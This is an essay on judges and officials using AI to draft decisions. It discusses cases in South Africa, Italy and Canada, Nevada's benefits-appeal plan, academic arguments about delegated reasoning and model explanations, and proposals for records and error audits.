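In Johannesburg, a wealthy divorced father wanted to move his two children from a private school to a cheaper one. An acting judge ordered that they stay, and later ruled that this order should apply while the father tried to appeal. The father's lawyers checked the citations in the later ruling and found about a dozen errors. Some quotations didn't appear in the cases cited for them, and one case, mentioned in five paragraphs, didn't exist.

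Judge Wright (2026), writing for the majority in *FJL v TGO*, thought the order was correct and declined to discuss AI. Lawyers for both parents agreed that the errors didn't make the ruling void.

Judge Opperman agreed with the result but wrote separately about the errors. She thought AI was the most plausible explanation for the invented case, but did not find that the acting judge had used it, because he had not yet had a chance to respond. She considered the father's objections afresh, using real authorities, and also decided that the children should stay. If she had been able to conclude that "the true decision maker was a machine", she would have held that the father had been denied his constitutional right to have a court decide his dispute.

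India's Supreme Court had taken a stricter view four weeks earlier, in a company-law case that Opperman quotes. It held that a ruling that relies on invented precedents is "no decision in the eyes of the law", even if they did not affect the outcome. Under that rule, the father would have won a fresh hearing.

The Indian rule is easy to apply because nobody has to prove who did the thinking, and it gives judges a strong reason to check their citations. But it can be hard on people who did nothing wrong. The mother's lawyers had not supplied the false citations, and under the Indian rule her children would have waited even longer to find out where they would go to school. Opperman's approach seems fairer to the parties, provided the appeal court has time to decide the question again.

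Neither approach would catch a machine-written judgment whose citations were all correct. *The right to a human judge*, by the law firm Webber Wentzel, points out that the errors came to light only because the father's lawyers looked for them. South African law makes no provision for disclosing how a judge drafted a ruling, and machine drafting will be harder to detect as models make fewer mistakes.

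In Italy, a judge who hears small civil cases in the Sardinian town of Oristano forgot to delete part of a chatbot's reply from a ruling against a local company. In that text, the chatbot offered to word a paragraph in the style of a court ruling, in line with the chosen approach. The company appealed and lost, according to UA.News' *Court in Cagliari upholds ruling containing fragment of judge's dialogue with AI*.

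The appeal court in Cagliari held that the judge had made the decision and that AI had played a secondary role. A trace of a conversation with a chatbot didn't prove that the judge had let it interpret the law, assess the evidence or decide the case. Such proof would presumably have changed the result, since the court said the law reserves those tasks for judges. The company has taken the case to Italy's Supreme Court.

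The chatbot mentioned a chosen approach, which fits the Cagliari court's view because it suggests that someone had already picked one. But the judge might have thought of the approach independently or picked it from a list the chatbot offered. The rest of the conversation would probably show which.

Italy's judicial council recommends that AI support only the preparatory stages of a decision, and that the parties have equal information and a chance to check and challenge what the software produces (CSM, *Raccomandazioni sull'uso dell'intelligenza artificiale nell'amministrazione della giustizia*, 2025). A company that learns about the chatbot from a passing mention in the ruling has had no such chance before losing. The council updated its recommendations on 22 July 2026, as Iannone (2026), an appeal judge in Naples, notes.

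### Judging the decision by its text

Canadian judges have tended to treat the use of software as irrelevant. Canada's immigration department has a spreadsheet-based tool called Chinook, which lets officers view many applications together and helps them write notes in standard wording. In *Haghshenas*, a 2023 case about a refused work permit, the applicant argued that the decision came from AI. The Federal Court found that an officer had made it with some input from software. The judge upheld the refusal because he thought the court should ask only whether the decision was reasonable, whatever tools the officer had used. On this approach, the applicant needed to show a flaw in the decision itself, such as a failure to address an important part of the application.

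A refusal made up of stock phrases often fails to answer the applicant's main point, and a court can see the gap. Reading the reasons is a much weaker check when a language model wrote them, because the model can write a specific answer to every point even if the officer has considered none of them.

### Five minutes per appeal

Nevada's employment department planned to use a Google AI service for appeals about unemployment benefits. According to *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners* (Pasquale, 2025), the software would use the hearing transcript and the evidence to recommend approving, denying or modifying the claim, and would supply an analysis. A human referee would then sign or revise the decision. The department expected this to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes.

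Five minutes isn't long enough to read much evidence. If people speak at about 150 words a minute and read at about 250, the transcript of a 30-minute hearing takes 18 minutes to read. A referee who conducted the hearing might remember enough to judge the draft, but anyone else could do little more than read it and check a fact or two.

Under the plan, the department would investigate whenever a referee disagreed with the software. This is a sensible way to find faults in the software, but it also makes disagreeing more work for the referee than signing. An appeal to the courts might not help the claimant either. Experts warned that a Nevada court can't substitute its own judgment for the referee's, so a wrong finding of fact could stand even if no person had weighed the evidence for it.

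Pasquale, a law professor, argues that some thinking can't be delegated. He draws on *Tickner v Chapman*, an Australian case about a proposed development on land that Aboriginal women considered sacred. A statute required the minister to consider people's submissions, but he relied on a summary. Justice Burchett said that staff could help the minister find out what the submissions contained, but that he had to evaluate them himself. Justice Kiefel added that a minister who reads only a summary is considering "someone else's view".

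Pasquale doesn't apply this rule to every decision. He sees no need for a person to think hard about a fishing licence, or about a fine for a driver filmed running a red light, as long as people can appeal to a human. He doesn't expect a minister to read every page of a 700-page file, but he does expect the person deciding to consider the main arguments that could change the result. In Daniel's claim, that would mean reading what both doctors wrote, which might take ten minutes.

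The argument is weaker when both sides agree to a machine's help. The American Arbitration Association, which runs a private alternative to the courts, introduced an AI arbitrator in November 2025 for construction disputes that the parties agree to settle on documents alone. The program assesses the claims and drafts an award, and a human arbitrator reviews it before it becomes final. Two building firms may reasonably prefer a quick, cheap award to one that a person has reasoned through from the start. A worker who has lost her job doesn't have that choice, because she can't take her claim to a different unemployment office.

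### Clerks have always written drafts

Defenders of machine drafting often point out that clerks have long drafted judgments for judges, and civil servants draft letters for ministers. If a judge may sign a draft written by a clerk, it is hard to see why she shouldn't be allowed to sign one written by a program.

Pasquale replies that a clerk applies legal reasoning to a world they have some experience of, whereas a language model only predicts the next piece of text. This is the weaker part of his case, because the fact that a model drafts by predicting text doesn't determine how well the draft analyses the file. A good model may analyse it better than a tired clerk.

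His stronger point is that the comparison with clerks doesn't help where the law requires the decision-maker to consider the case personally. A minister who signs a letter without considering the case fails in that duty whether a civil servant or a chatbot wrote it. If he is right, some uses of clerks were careless too, and the comparison doesn't excuse careless use of machines.

A judge can also ask a clerk what the draft leaves out, and the clerk can answer from having read the file, whereas a model's answer would need testing. A clerk who can't write reasons that support the decision may say so, which gives the judge a chance to reconsider, but a model asked for reasons to refuse will usually write some. A clerk who drafts the reasons also has the discipline of writing them out, which perhaps nobody has when a model drafts them.

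Judges can also rely on a machine without intending to. Pasquale mentions two American federal judges whose staff used generative AI to draft court orders. The orders misquoted state law and attributed invented quotations to defendants.

In *FJL v TGO*, Opperman surveyed Britain, Canada, Australia and the United States and concluded that AI is generally acceptable there for summaries, research, editing and help with drafting, if the judge checks the output. Lord Justice Birss, an English appeal judge, has said that he used ChatGPT to summarise an area of law. Opperman found no reported case in which a judge had let AI decide the outcome. But "help with drafting" could mean correcting the grammar of a judge's reasons or supplying reasons the judge didn't have, and only the first leaves the reasoning to the judge.

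An official who hasn't yet decided can still adopt a machine's reasons as her own, much as a doctor can check a model's argument for a diagnosis. To do so, Daniel's official would have to compare the draft with both medical reports and be willing to change her mind.

### What a machine can tell us about a person's decision

Suppose the official who refused Daniel's claim has left the agency, and a tribunal wants to know why she refused it. The agency gives the file to a model trained on her past decisions. The model correctly predicts a refusal and writes that she preferred the consultant because Daniel's doctor had supplied no test results.

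*LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (Wang, 2026) distinguishes between predicting a decision, giving a rationale for it and explaining it. The model's correct prediction is evidence that it has captured a pattern in the official's decisions, and its paragraph about test results shows that it can write a plausible rationale. To call that paragraph an explanation, we would need further evidence that it matches what led the official to refuse.

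A model can predict a decision correctly and write a good rationale for it but still get the explanation wrong. If the official always sided with consultants, the model could learn that habit, predict the refusal from it, and write a persuasive paragraph about missing tests. Even a faithful account of the model's own calculation would only describe how the model predicted the refusal, not why the official refused.

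Wang's paper is about research into human behaviour and argues for a standard without testing it, but the standard suits official decisions well. Under it, researchers should state exactly what the account claims and show that a system that merely invents reasons after learning the outcome couldn't do as well. They should choose evidence that suits the claim and apply their conclusion only to the kind of case they tested.

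In Wang's main example, a model's explanation for people's choices between gambles is that they dislike losses. To test this, researchers could describe the same gambles so that an outcome looks like a loss instead of a gain, and check whether people's choices change accordingly. Correctly predicting the original choices wouldn't be a sufficient test, because a general dislike of risk might have produced the same choices.

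The tribunal could look at other cases that Daniel's official decided. If the missing tests decided his claim, she should have sided with treating doctors more often when they did supply tests. If she almost always sided with the consultant even then, the model's account is probably wrong. The comparison is less reliable the less those cases resemble Daniel's, and even close matches show her usual practice rather than what she was thinking about his claim.

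The tribunal could also swap the outcome, as Wang suggests, by telling the model that the official had *allowed* the claim and asking for her reasons. If the model wrote an equally convincing letter about how long the doctor had known Daniel, neither letter would be much evidence of how she had decided. That result wouldn't show that the refusal was wrong, since a close case has reasonable arguments on both sides.

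### Records that could show who did the reasoning

In the NEH case, the government first gave the court 27 documents, which contained nothing about how anyone had selected the grants. It produced about 3,700 more after the judge ordered it to complete the record, and these revealed the use of ChatGPT. Few people who lose a benefit claim could fight for that much disclosure, so an agency that uses drafting software should save a short record of each decision as it goes along:

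| Record | What it helps to show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The official's own view, saved before she sees a draft | Whether she had grounds of her own | She might write one vague line |
| Her instructions to the model | Whether she asked for an assessment or for reasons to refuse | She might have used another tool as well |
| The documents she gave the model | Whether the draft could take account of the evidence it rejects | The model may have ignored some of them |
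| The first draft and her changes to it | What she corrected or added | A careful reader may find nothing to correct |
| A log of the files she opened | Whether she could have checked the draft | Opening a report isn't the same as reading it |

The official's note of her own view is probably the most useful. Courts distrust reasons that appear after a decision, and a dated note shows which came first. In Daniel's case, she could type "Consultant measured strength, GP did no tests, March notes normal" in less than a minute, and it would reveal more about her thinking than a page of fluent prose. Writing the note would also restore some of the discipline that the software removes. The note is less useful if the software recommends an outcome first, so an agency should hide the recommendation until the official has saved her note.

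Records of single cases can't show whether officials generally catch mistakes. If referees approve 98% of drafts, the drafts may be excellent or the referees may not be reading them. Pasquale discusses the legal scholar Adam Samaha's idea of "thoughtfulness audits". Samaha himself had doubts about them, because he thought that rubber-stamping was hard to define and verify, and that audits cost money.

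An agency could avoid the problem of definition by testing whether referees notice errors. Suppose it adds 50 drafts with serious mistakes to the referees' work and withdraws them before any letter goes out. If the referees catch only 10, their review stops about a fifth of such mistakes. If 400 of 10,000 ordinary drafts contain a serious mistake, about 320 would reach claimants uncorrected. The true number would be higher if the planted mistakes were easier to spot than real ones.

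Judges are a harder case because their deliberations are confidential, for good reasons. A court could seal a judge's exchanges with a chatbot and let only an appeal court or a disciplinary body open them, and only when something such as an invented case gives cause for doubt. If the acting judge in Johannesburg did use a chatbot, Opperman might have learned from the judge's instructions whether he had asked it to find authorities for a decision he had already reached or to make the decision for him.
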